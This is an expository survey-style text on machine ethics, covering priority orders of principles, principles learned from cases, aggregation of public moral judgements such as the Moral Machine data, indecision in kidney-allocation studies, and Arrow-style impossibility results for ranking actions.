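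Their main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move and then wait for them to do so, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying. Its first priority is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay, which share a separate priority level.

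If the goals are on the lowest level, the robot asks instead of using its horn. For an urgent delivery, the designer can move the goals above annoyance. Both plans get the robot to its destination, but only the horn avoids a delay, so the robot now uses the horn. Near the operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent, because safety still ranks above the goals. Grandi and colleagues recommend never moving the goals above safety.

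A program can compare two plans quickly under the inclusion rule, whereas comparing two scenarios in a CP-net is hard in general. Finding out whether a better plan exists is still difficult. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problems grow.

### Starting from a partial order of values

A designer may be sure that some values outrank others but unsure about the rest. For this case, *Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) starts from a strict partial order on values.

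In the paper's example, a doctor can save a patient's life by treating them or hand out chocolates to eleven patients. Each action gets one score for human life and another for the pleasure of chocolate. Treating the patient scores (10, 0), and handing out chocolates scores (0, 11), with one point for each patient's pleasure.

| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summing | 10 against 11 | hand out chocolates |
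| Pareto | each action is better on one value | gap |
| Superiority, with life above chocolate | treating is better on the higher value | treat the patient |

The Pareto rule prefers an action only if it is better on at least one value and no worse on any other. Superiority adds the ranking of values. An action o is better than an action o′ if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- o scores higher than o′ on at least one value.
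- For every value on which o scores lower, there is a value that outranks it and on which o scores higher.

If the designer ranks no values, the second condition means that o may not score lower on anything, and the rule is the same as Pareto.

Gervois and colleagues prove that the preferences this rule yields form a strict partial order, meaning that they are transitive and that no two actions are each better than the other. The second property is easier to prove. Suppose o and o′ were each better than the other. Among the values on which o scores higher, let z be one that none of the others outranks. Because o′ is better than o, some value on which o′ scores higher outranks z. Because o is better than o′, some value on which o scores higher outranks that value. Outranking is transitive, so this last value also outranks z, which contradicts the choice of z.

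The proof requires the ranking of values to be transitive. Otherwise, w could outrank x, x outrank y, y outrank z, and z outrank w. Then, if one action were better on w and y and another were better on x and z, each action would be better than the other.

The theorem doesn't show that the order over actions is complete, and in general it isn't. Suppose the doctor had promised the patients chocolates, and the designer hasn't ranked keeping promises against life or pleasure. On life, pleasure and promises, treating the patient now scores (10, 0, 0) and handing out chocolates scores (0, 11, 1). Nothing outranks either the broken promise or the lost life, so the two actions can't be compared. The designer can fix this by ranking life above promises.

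If she ranks every value against every other, the rule becomes lexicographic, and any two actions with different scores are comparable. Gervois and colleagues note that this helps to find a single action to take, but that permitting only one action may be too restrictive. They don't intend superiority to settle every ethical decision.

They also point out that the score of 11 depends on a choice to add up the separate pleasures of eleven people. If the score were instead the greatest pleasure that any one person gets, handing out chocolates would score (0, 1), and summing the two scores would also favour treating the patient.

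The rules differ in when they leave gaps.

| Rule | When there is a gap between two actions |
|---|---|
| Summing | never |
| Counting by rank | never |
| Inclusion by level | at the first level where they differ, each satisfies a value that the other doesn't |
| Pareto | each is better on some value |
| Superiority | each is better on some value that none of the other's advantages outranks |

### Learning the principle from cases

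A designer can also have a program work out how the principles combine. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes how GenEth does this from cases on which ethicists agree. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case consists of the better action's number minus the worse action's for each duty.

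One set of cases is about whether a car should take control from its driver. Each action is scored on five duties, in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Leaving him in control scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) and taking over scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1). The ethicists favour leaving him in control, so the case is represented by the first score minus the second, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2).

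GenEth begins with a principle on which all actions are equally preferable. It then narrows the principle until it no longer gives any verdict that the ethicists reject. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program asks for another relevant feature or a finer scale. From six driving cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

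1. It is at least 1 better on staying in lane.
2. It is at least 1 better on preventing collisions.
3. It is at least 1 better on preventing harm.
4. It is at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm.
5. It is at most 1 worse on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Anderson and Anderson call this principle complete, meaning that it covers every correct verdict in the training cases. They intend such principles to sort actions into ranked classes, with equally good actions in the same class. Their starting point suggests reading "preferable" as "at least as good as", so that two actions tie if each is preferable to the other. On that reading, the driving principle is also complete as a relation, because its conditions hold in at least one direction for any two actions. But it isn't transitive. Consider three actions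 that score the same on the other three duties.

| Action | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | −1 |
| L | 0 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 |

K is at least as good as L by condition 1, and L is at least as good as M by condition 5. But K is not at least as good as M, because K is 2 worse on preventing harm and no better on anything else. A program that compared only K with L and L with M could put K at the top of its list, although M is better.

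Condition 1 also shows how little can be learned from only six cases, since it ranks a car that stays in its lane at least as high as one that swerves to save someone's life. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle doesn't cover everything one would expect of such a car, and they expect more cases to refine it.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how a robot for elderly people uses a principle of this kind. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which a program built from an ethicist's examples, uses these facts to score each of six actions on seven duties. The robot then sorts the actions and does the top one.

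The scores change with the situation. Anderson and Anderson imagine a resident who is busy talking and tells the robot he will take his medication later. The robot accepts this at first, out of respect for his autonomy. Once a further delay would leave him in pain, its duty to prevent harm takes priority, and it fetches a nurse.

Anderson and Anderson tested the principles that GenEth had learned in four areas, including driving, by putting 28 dilemmas to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. However, about 60% of the dilemmas came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

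### Reporting that the principles do not decide

The model in *Formal Raising* also counts violations starting from the highest priority. In its example, protecting life has a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, but only the order of these numbers matters.

In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates the property about life, which has priority 100, and lying violates the one about truthfulness. The two answers first differ on the property about life, so lying is better. The list contains no exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the lie as a violation. The same comparison permits disclosing private information in an emergency to prevent serious harm.

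Designers can also mark a property as hard, which makes any action that violates it worse than any action that violates no hard property. The list's example is non-discrimination, which the paper illustrates with a discriminatory action that would avoid only a minor inconvenience. But protecting life isn't marked as hard, so the program would also choose an action that endangers someone's life over one that discriminates. The mark puts non-discrimination above the entire list, even though its priority is only 80.

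Two actions are formally tied if they have the same number of violations at every priority. The program reports that the model is underdetermined, as it would for the road and the field with power lines in the emergency landing. A person can then decide, the designers can add a property, or the system can use a criterion unrelated to ethics.

The report is useful because equal counts can arise in different ways. The actions may be equally good, or they may differ in something that the properties don't cover. Equal counts can also arise when two properties share a priority and each action violates a different one, and the designer may have no view on which violation is worse. The program can't distinguish these cases, but its report alerts someone who might be able to.

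### Can a small difference outweigh everything below it?

A drawback of strict priority is that a minor harm to a higher-ranked value outweighs any amount of harm to lower-ranked ones. Suppose that landing in one field would bruise a farm worker, while landing at the only other site would kill a herd of cattle, wreck the aircraft and cut off a town's electricity. The landing policy puts people first, so the aircraft has to choose the second site, with a penalty of 7 rather than 8. Superiority, which Gervois and colleagues describe as absolute, has the same problem. With life ranked above chocolate, (10.1, 0) is better than (10, 1,000,000). If the highest value is measured finely enough, two actions almost never score the same on it, so the lower values almost never affect the choice.

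On the other hand, under strict priority, no quantity of chocolates can justify letting the patient die. Strict priority also requires only a ranking, not a measure of how much more one principle matters than another. Its decisions are easy to explain because, as Grandi and colleagues note, a single value or set of values always determines the choice between two plans.

One way to soften a strict ranking of principles is to give the principles weights and add up the violations. The order remains complete and transitive because every plan gets a single number, but someone has to choose the weights, as Limarga, Song and colleagues found in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*. In their example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, and people will get hurt unless it evacuates them immediately.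 When the researchers combined safety and fire damage into one score, putting out the fire first scored as well as evacuating first. When they applied safety first and damage second, only plans that began with evacuation remained. They ask when it is acceptable to let someone get injured to prevent severe damage to a building, but give no figure.

Any fixed exchange rate also brings back the doctor's problem on a larger scale. If life counts 100 times as much as chocolate, treating the patient is worth 1,000, and giving chocolates to 1,001 people is worth more.

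For yes-or-no principles, strict priority is equivalent to giving each principle more weight than all the lower ones combined. But if scores can vary continuously, some lexicographic orders have no utility function. In the landing policy, reducing the weight on people from 8 to 6 would let the aircraft choose the bruise, but it would also let it kill the farm worker, because the policy doesn't distinguish a death from a bruise. Changing the weights therefore works only if the policy also records how serious a violation is.

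The other common remedy is a threshold. *Formal Raising* mentions this option, along with partial orders and priorities that depend on context, because a total priority order may be too rigid. With a threshold on the difference between two actions, the agent can ignore small differences on the higher value. For example, the doctor might ignore differences of less than 1 on life and decide by chocolate instead.

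| Action | Life | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 9.4 | 5 |
| R | 8.8 | 10 |

P and Q differ by 0.6 on life, so she prefers Q for the chocolate. Likewise, she prefers R to Q. But P and R differ by 1.2, so she prefers P to R. This gives the cycle P ≻ R ≻ Q ≻ P. The bounds in Anderson and Anderson's principle are also thresholds on differences, and they make transitivity fail with K, L and M. A loss of 1 on staying in lane makes no difference under condition 5, but a gain of 1 does under condition 1.

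Alternatively, a threshold can apply to each action separately. Under the landing policy, an injury could count as harming people only if it needs hospital treatment. Bruising the farm worker would then violate no principle, and the aircraft would land there. Each plan still has its own list of violations, so the order remains complete and transitive. The drawback is that one of two almost identical injuries can count as harm while the other doesn't, and a broken arm counts the same as a death.

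A fixed threshold of this kind is hard to avoid. Every emergency landing involves some risk to people, and the route planner lists a principle whenever a plan risks violating it, so someone has to decide how much risk counts. If the threshold is very low, almost every landing violates the highest principle and the agent has to choose by the lower ones, but if it is high, the agent ignores real dangers to people. Strict priority is therefore most plausible for a few grave violations with a threshold that the designers have stated and defended, and least plausible for quantities such as minor injuries or small risks, where the amount matters.

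## Building the order from people's judgements

A designer can ask many people which of two scenarios is morally better and build an order from their answers, instead of ranking principles herself. The usual procedure has five steps: choose pairs of scenarios, collect answers, fit a scoring model to each person's answers, combine the models, and use the combined score to choose between the options that come up. This nearly always produces a complete order, whether or not the respondents' own preferences are complete.

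### A voting system for driverless cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied this procedure to driverless cars. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare. A session has 13 of these dilemmas. The dataset held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

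The researchers described each option with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count characters of different types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The model gives each person a list of weights β, one for each number. Her score for an option x is β·x, the weighted sum of its numbers. Each time she judges a pair, random noise shifts both scores, so the probability that she chooses x over z is

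P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, she chooses each option half the time. If x is ahead by 1, she chooses it 84% of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, 98% of the time. A program finds the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' weights. The car scores each available option with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this only for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it.

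Averaging can overrule a majority. Suppose there are three voters and only two features, and the car can spare either one adult or two dogs.

| | Weight per adult | Weight per dog | Score for one adult | Score for two dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Voter 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Voter 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Two of the three voters would spare the adult. According to the model, a voter picked at random would do so 56% of the time. But the average weights favour the dogs, because voter 3 has a much larger difference between her scores than the other voters do.

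Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. For 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the choice made using the average weights with the one chosen by a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how closely averaging reproduces the models' vote, not how well the models predict people's answers. The researchers had no record of what the 1.3 million people would jointly choose.

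The individual models are the weaker part. In a simulation with ten features, the fitted models led to the right choice 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine has 23 features and about 14 answers per voter, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede may be too few. When a person gives fewer answers than there are weights, some set of weights usually fits all her answers, and doubling those weights fits them even better. Something other than her answers must then limit the size of her weights, and this limit also affects how much she influences the average.

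They describe two improvements from later work. One assumes that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each voter's answers help to fit everyone's model. The other came from a project with a Pittsburgh food charity that involved a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered as many as 100 questions each. Their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

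### A score ranks pairs that nobody judged

As with weighted principles, an order based on a score is complete and transitive whatever the weights are. With the three voters' average weights, sparing seven adults ties with sparing ten dogs, at 7.0 each. None of the voters' own scores gives that tie, and perhaps nobody has ever considered the choice. So the completeness of a fitted order is not evidence that people's moral preferences are complete.

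The designer's choice of pairs determines which of these rankings the answers can support. If a feature never differs within a pair, the answers contain no information about its weight. If all the pairs are about fatal crashes, the score still ranks everyday manoeuvres, but only by extrapolation. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* the criticism that driverless cars will rarely face stark life-and-death choices. More often they will face choices such as whether to cross a solid double line to overtake a slow cyclist when the passenger is late for a meeting.

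Public opinion can also produce an order with gaps if the designer fits rules instead of a score. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose learning from the public the kind of principle that GenEth learns from ethicists. In their example, a patient refuses medication, and a robot can accept this or notify a doctor. One action is preferable to the other if it is at least 1 better on preventing harm, or if it is at least 2 better on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy. Suppose notifying the doctor is 1 better on benefit, 2 worse on autonomy and equal on preventing harm. Neither action meets either condition, so the principle doesn't rank them, and the robot may do either.

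### What a forced choice can hide

Moral Machine has no "I can't decide" button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forcing people to choose makes those with incomplete preferences appear to make mistakes.

They assume that a person judges options by two separate utilities and can't compare two options if each is better on a different utility. If she has to choose anyway, she adds the utilities with weight w on one and 1 − w on the other, and w varies from one occasion to the next.

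For example, a doctor has one kidney to give and cares about how many years a patient would gain from it and how many years the patient has waited. Patient X would gain 20 years and has waited 1. Patient Y would gain 14 years and has waited 6. X would gain 6 more years than Y but has waited 5 fewer, so the doctor chooses X whenever her weight on years gained is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses X about 68% of the time.

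Now suppose the doctor must choose between X and patient W, who has also waited 1 year but would gain 21 years. She always chooses W because there is no trade-off. At her average weight, W scores 0.5 higher than X, just as X scores 0.5 higher than Y. For each pair, a model with the same noise for every pair, such as the one for Moral Machine, therefore predicts a 68% chance that she chooses the higher-scoring patient. It doesn't distinguish a small but clear advantage from a conflict between two values.

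Benavoli and colleagues prove that under these assumptions a fully rational person looks like someone with one utility function who makes random errors, with larger errors where her utilities conflict. This matters in their model of a machine that assists her, because a machine that is certain of her utility function and believes she makes errors never gains by letting her decide. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. The proof depends on an assumed account of how people choose under pressure, so it shows that forced choice could hide these conflicts, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

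### Letting people toss a coin

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment, with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also choose to toss a coin.

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
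|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Allowed to toss a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

In the forced group, which had no coin to toss, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. If people in the other group tossed a coin only when they considered the patients equally good, splitting their coin tosses evenly should give the same share, but it gives 77%. Ignoring the coin tosses gives 89%. The researchers rejected both methods as explanations of the forced group's votes (p < 0.01). If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin tosses would have been votes for the more popular patient had there been no coin. Many people who tossed a coin therefore leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it.

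The researchers also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most toss a coin when they can. Suppose 90% of forced answers favour the lighter drinker. A model like the one for Moral Machine, fitted to that pair alone, would then give each drink a weight of about 1.28, since Φ(1.28) is 0.90. Five drinks would count for 6.4, which could outweigh many other differences between patients, although most of the same people didn't want even one drink to decide who got the kidney. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out when they combine many voters. This works for random slips, but it doesn't remove a leaning that most voters share.

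In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 132 people 40 questions each, again with the option of tossing a coin. They left out the 26 people who never chose the coin and tried several explanations of when the other 106 chose it.

| Model | When the person is undecided | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | no explanation | 30 |
| Small difference | the patients' scores are close | 29 |
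| Both good | both patients have high scores | 22 |
| Large difference | the patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both poor | both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Standard logit | the usual statistical model | 5 |
| Random | at random | 1 |
| Dominance | neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

No single explanation fits everyone. The neural network came first most often, but for the median person it predicted new answers slightly worse than the random model.

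The dominance model comes closest to treating conflicts between values as gaps in people's preferences. It was not the best fit for any participant, which counts against the idea that people are undecided whenever values conflict. But the model is crude. With three independent features, one patient is better on all three only about a quarter of the time, so unless the model's threshold allows some losses, it predicts far more indecision than the 30% found in the first study. People may well find some trade-offs easy and others impossible.

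A person's wish to toss a coin is also ambiguous, because she may think that the patients are equally good (a tie), that she can't compare them (a gap), or that nobody should decide such a thing. To separate the first two, a researcher could make one patient slightly better off, as with the surviving block of the pyramids, and ask again. If she still wants to toss a coin, her original answer wasn't an exact tie, though she may be ignoring small differences.

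Later researchers have made the same comparison with language models. According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on people's answers makes it agree with people more and express indecision more often, but the model is still often undecided in the wrong cases. The paper suggests training models to match the distribution of human answers for each pair instead of a single answer.

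### Whether people give the same answer twice

A designer who asks each question once also assumes that people would answer it the same way again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies, with 30 and 82 participants. Each person completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, answering 60 questions per session about who should get a kidney. Six of the questions appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients and their features in a different order.

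Three of the six questions were uncontroversial, with more than 90% of participants agreeing, and three were controversial, with less than 75% agreeing. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. In the second study, stability was at least 99% for each uncontroversial question and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Across both studies, people changed their answers to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time.

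Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations of a question would score about 59% on this measure, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance. Most people are therefore far from random, but they vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If each answer independently has an 86% chance of being a person's usual one, their comparisons of the three pairs among three scenarios will all match their usual answers only 64% of the time. A designer who asks each question once may find a cycle in the answers of someone whose usual answers are transitive.

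Few of the changes seem to be misclicks. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers were less stable when people found the question harder or took longer over it. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to separate sessions, and the models' predictions differed significantly, so people may change how they weigh the features as well as their individual answers.

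Benavoli and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, but it also fits a person who has a complete order and makes more errors when two scenarios are close. Asking several times at least identifies the unstable pairs, which the designer can then ask about in more detail or leave unranked. With a single round of questions, the designer would record a preference for each of these pairs.

### Three voters and a cycle

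Even if everyone had a stable and complete order, combining the orders would be a problem. Suppose three people rank three scenarios:

- Person 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Person 2: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Person 3: C ≻ A ≻ B

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so majority voting gives the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The group relation is complete but has no best option, even though each person has a best option.

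Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem if there are enough scenarios. Suppose ten people rank ten scenarios, and each person's ranking is the previous person's with the top scenario moved to the bottom. Nine of the ten people then prefer the first scenario to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine prefer the tenth to the first.

The Moral Machine system can't produce a cycle, because it averages the voters' weights before it compares any scenarios. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in a model like theirs, the option with the highest average score is a winner under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The theorem applies only to votes generated by the averaged model, in which voters share one set of scores and differ only by random noise. It doesn't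 show that the choice of voting rule is unimportant for the real voters' rankings, because the generated votes can't form a majority cycle even if the real rankings do.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. His impossibility theorem is about rules that take each person's complete order and return a group ranking. In its usual modern form, it has five conditions:

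- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual orders.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X strictly above Y.
- Independence: how the group ranks X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Complete order: the group ranking is always complete and transitive.

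If there are at least three scenarios and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule satisfies all five.

The proof uses the three rankings from the majority cycle. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking puts X above Y whenever everyone in the set strictly prefers X to Y, whatever anyone else thinks. By unanimity, the set of all people is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, the second ranks B ≻ C ≻ A, and everyone outside the set ranks C ≻ A ≻ B.

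Everyone in the decisive set prefers B to C, so the group ranking has B ≻ C. Because the ranking is complete, either A ≻ C or C ≽ A.

- If A ≻ C, the first part has got its way alone, since everyone else prefers C to A.
- If C ≽ A, then B ≻ C and transitivity give B ≻ A. The second part has got its way alone, since everyone else prefers A to B.

By independence, that part's preference would determine the ranking of this pair whatever people thought of other scenarios. A further argument from unanimity, independence and transitivity shows that the same holds for every pair, so the part is itself decisive. Repeating the split gives smaller decisive sets until only one person is left, who is a dictator.

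The proof relies on completeness in the step "either A ≻ C or C ≽ A". If the group ranking may leave A and C uncompared, neither case has to hold and the proof cannot continue. The next step needs transitivity to draw a conclusion about B from C ≽ A, which allows a tie between C and A. Dropping either requirement makes it possible to avoid the proof's conclusion.

### Leaving gaps, calling them ties or counting positions

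The simplest way to avoid this problem is to rank X at least as high as Y exactly when everyone does. This unanimity rule is transitive and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, but it isn't complete. With two people who rank A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ C ≻ A, it puts B above C and leaves A unranked against both. With all three people from the cycle, it leaves every pair unranked.

In a large group, a strict unanimity rule would leave almost every pair unranked. One of Boerstler and colleagues' uncontroversial questions was about two patients who would gain the same number of years of life. One had waited six years longer, was less obese and would be able to work more hours, but 0.5% of the answers favoured the other, so the rule would not rank them.

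Amartya Sen's Pareto-extension rule fills these gaps with ties. It ranks X at least as good as Y unless everyone finds Y at least as good as X and someone strictly prefers Y. For the same two people, the rule gives B ≻ C, A ∼ B and A ∼ C. The relation is complete and its strict preferences are transitive, so they never form a cycle and there is always a best option. But the ties aren't transitive, because B and C both tie with A although B is better than C.

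Sen's rule has exactly the same strict preferences as the unanimity rule, and its best options are the unanimity rule's maximal options, so its ties behave like gaps. Completeness of this kind therefore doesn't change which options the agent may choose. The rule also gives every person a veto, since one person's objection is enough to turn a strict preference into a tie. Allan Gibbard proved that any rule with transitive strict preferences that meets Arrow's other conditions gives some group of people the power to decide when they agree, and gives each member of that group a veto.

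Scoring rules keep completeness and transitivity but drop independence. The best known is the Borda count, which gives a scenario one point for each scenario below it in each person's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two voters and five scenarios.

| Ranking | v | w | x | y | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≻ u ≻ v ≻ y ≻ w | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| y ≻ w ≻ x ≻ u ≻ v | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
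| Total | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Here x wins. If u and v become unavailable and the voters rank the rest as before, y gets 3 points, x gets 2 and w gets 1, so y wins. An agent that recounts for each menu therefore violates condition alpha, like the diner who switched from pie to brownies. An agent that counts once over a fixed list of scenarios avoids this, because it has a single complete order. But whether x ranks above y then depends on which other scenarios the designer put on the list.

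The points also have to be chosen. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, study a relation called position dominance, which needs no points. X dominates Y if at least as many people rank X first as rank Y first, at least as many rank X in the top two as rank Y in the top two, and so on down the list. Position dominance is transitive but not complete. Suppose two people rank A ≻ B ≻ C and one ranks B ≻ C ≻ A. More people rank A first, but more rank B in the top two, so neither dominates the other.

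| Points for 1st, 2nd and 3rd place | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | A ≻ B |
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 4 | 4 | A ∼ B |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | B ≻ A |

If one scenario position-dominates another, no scoring rule that gives higher places at least as many points can reverse their order. If neither dominates, their order depends on the points the designer chooses. The Borda count completes the partial order given by position dominance, but the rankings it adds reflect the choice of points at least as much as the voters' judgements.

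| Rule | Complete | Transitive | Independent | Result for the three-person cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | no | yes | a cycle |
| Unanimity | no | yes | yes | three gaps |
| Pareto-extension | yes | strict preferences only | yes | three ties |
| Position dominance | no | yes | no | three ties |
| Borda count | yes | yes | no | three ties |

Averaging fitted scores avoids Arrow's result differently, by using more information than rankings contain. Voter 3 won the choice between the adult and the dogs because her scores were so far apart. This is fair only if a point on one person's scale means as much as a point on another's. In the Moral Machine model, the noise sets the scale, so people who answer more consistently get larger weights and more influence. Consistency may reflect conviction, but it may also just mean that a person follows a simple rule.

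### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single complete objective. He drew on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which have the same structure as a majority cycle but are about the moral judgements one person may hold.

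A simple case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on adding people to a population. Each life has a number for how good it is, and any life above 0 is worth living.

- S (small): one million people at 100.
- M (mixed): the same million at 100, plus 99 million others at 1.
- L (large): 100 million people at 3.

Many people judge that M is at least as good as S, because the extra lives are worth living and nobody is worse off. They also judge that L is better than M, because it has more total well-being and no inequality. Finally, they judge that S is better than L, because lives at 3 are barely worth living. No complete order satisfies all three judgements, because L ≻ M and M ≽ S imply L ≻ S by transitivity, which contradicts the third.

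Eckersley proposed two alternatives: a partial order that leaves some of the contested pairs unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orders. He showed that impossibility theorems then become theorems about how much uncertainty a system must have. In this example, every complete order violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be a third or more.

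A defender of complete orders can reply that the theorems show only that the judgements conflict, so at least one must be wrong. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of well-being, give up the judgement that S is better than L. Leaving a pair unranked doesn't satisfy the judgement about that pair either, although it avoids asserting the opposite. Whether a gap is the right response to the conflict depends on what gaps in ethics are.

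Another objection is that a probability distribution over orders doesn't determine which action to choose. Suppose the system gives a probability of a third to each of the orders S ≻ L ≻ M, L ≻ M ≻ S and M ≻ S ≻ L, which have the same pattern as the three voters' rankings. If the system ranks each pair by the more probable preference, it gets the cycle S ≻ L ≻ M ≻ S. If it averages the positions instead, it gets a complete order in which all three populations tie. The uncertainty is useful only if the system responds to it in another way, such as by referring the decision to a person when the orders disagree.

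## Checking that the ranking can select an action

A relation built from principles or from people's answers may contain gaps, cycles or both. A cycle can leave an agent with nothing to choose, and a gap leaves it with options it can't rank against each other. The designer can find both before anyone uses the agent, because the conditions for having something to choose are easy to test.

### When every menu has a best option

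Amartya Sen gave a short proof that a reflexive and complete relation has a best option in every finite, non-empty menu if and only if it is acyclic.

Suppose the relation is reflexive, complete and acyclic, and we start from any option x in a finite menu. If x is not a best option, the menu contains some y that x is not at least as good as. By completeness y ≽ x, so y ≻ x, and we move to y and repeat. Each move leads to a strictly better option, so acyclicity rules out returning to an earlier one. With n options, the search therefore reaches a best option in at most n − 1 moves.

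Suppose there is a cycle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ ≻ x₁. In a menu of exactly these options, each has another strictly preferred to it, so none is best.

Completeness is also necessary, because a menu of two options that the relation doesn't rank against each other has no best option. A relation therefore has a best option in every finite menu exactly when it is reflexive, complete and acyclic, whether or not it is transitive.

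The result assumes that any finite set of options could be a menu. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) describes someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, but only faces two options at a time. Her preferences form a cycle, yet she always has a best option. A designer who knows that the members of a cycle can never all be available together doesn't need to remove the cycle.

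### What transitivity adds

Suppose x ≻ y, y ∼ z and z ∼ x. This relation is complete and acyclic, but it isn't transitive, since y ≽ z and z ≽ x would then imply y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

| Menu | Best options |
|---|---|
| x, y | x |
| y, z | y and z |
| x, z | x and z |
| x, y, z | x and z |

Every menu has a best option, but the policy violates condition beta, so no complete order yields it. When y and z are the only options, both are permissible. Adding x makes y impermissible while z stays permissible.

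Ties of this kind arise easily when people can't perceive small differences. Border says he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee for every n, but not between one microgram and ten million. The same could happen with tiny differences in risk to a patient.

Transitivity also makes it easier to find a best option. Suppose a program goes through the menu once, holding one option and swapping it for any new one that is at least as good. Without transitivity, it can start with x, swap x for z, swap z for y and finish with y, even though x is better than y.

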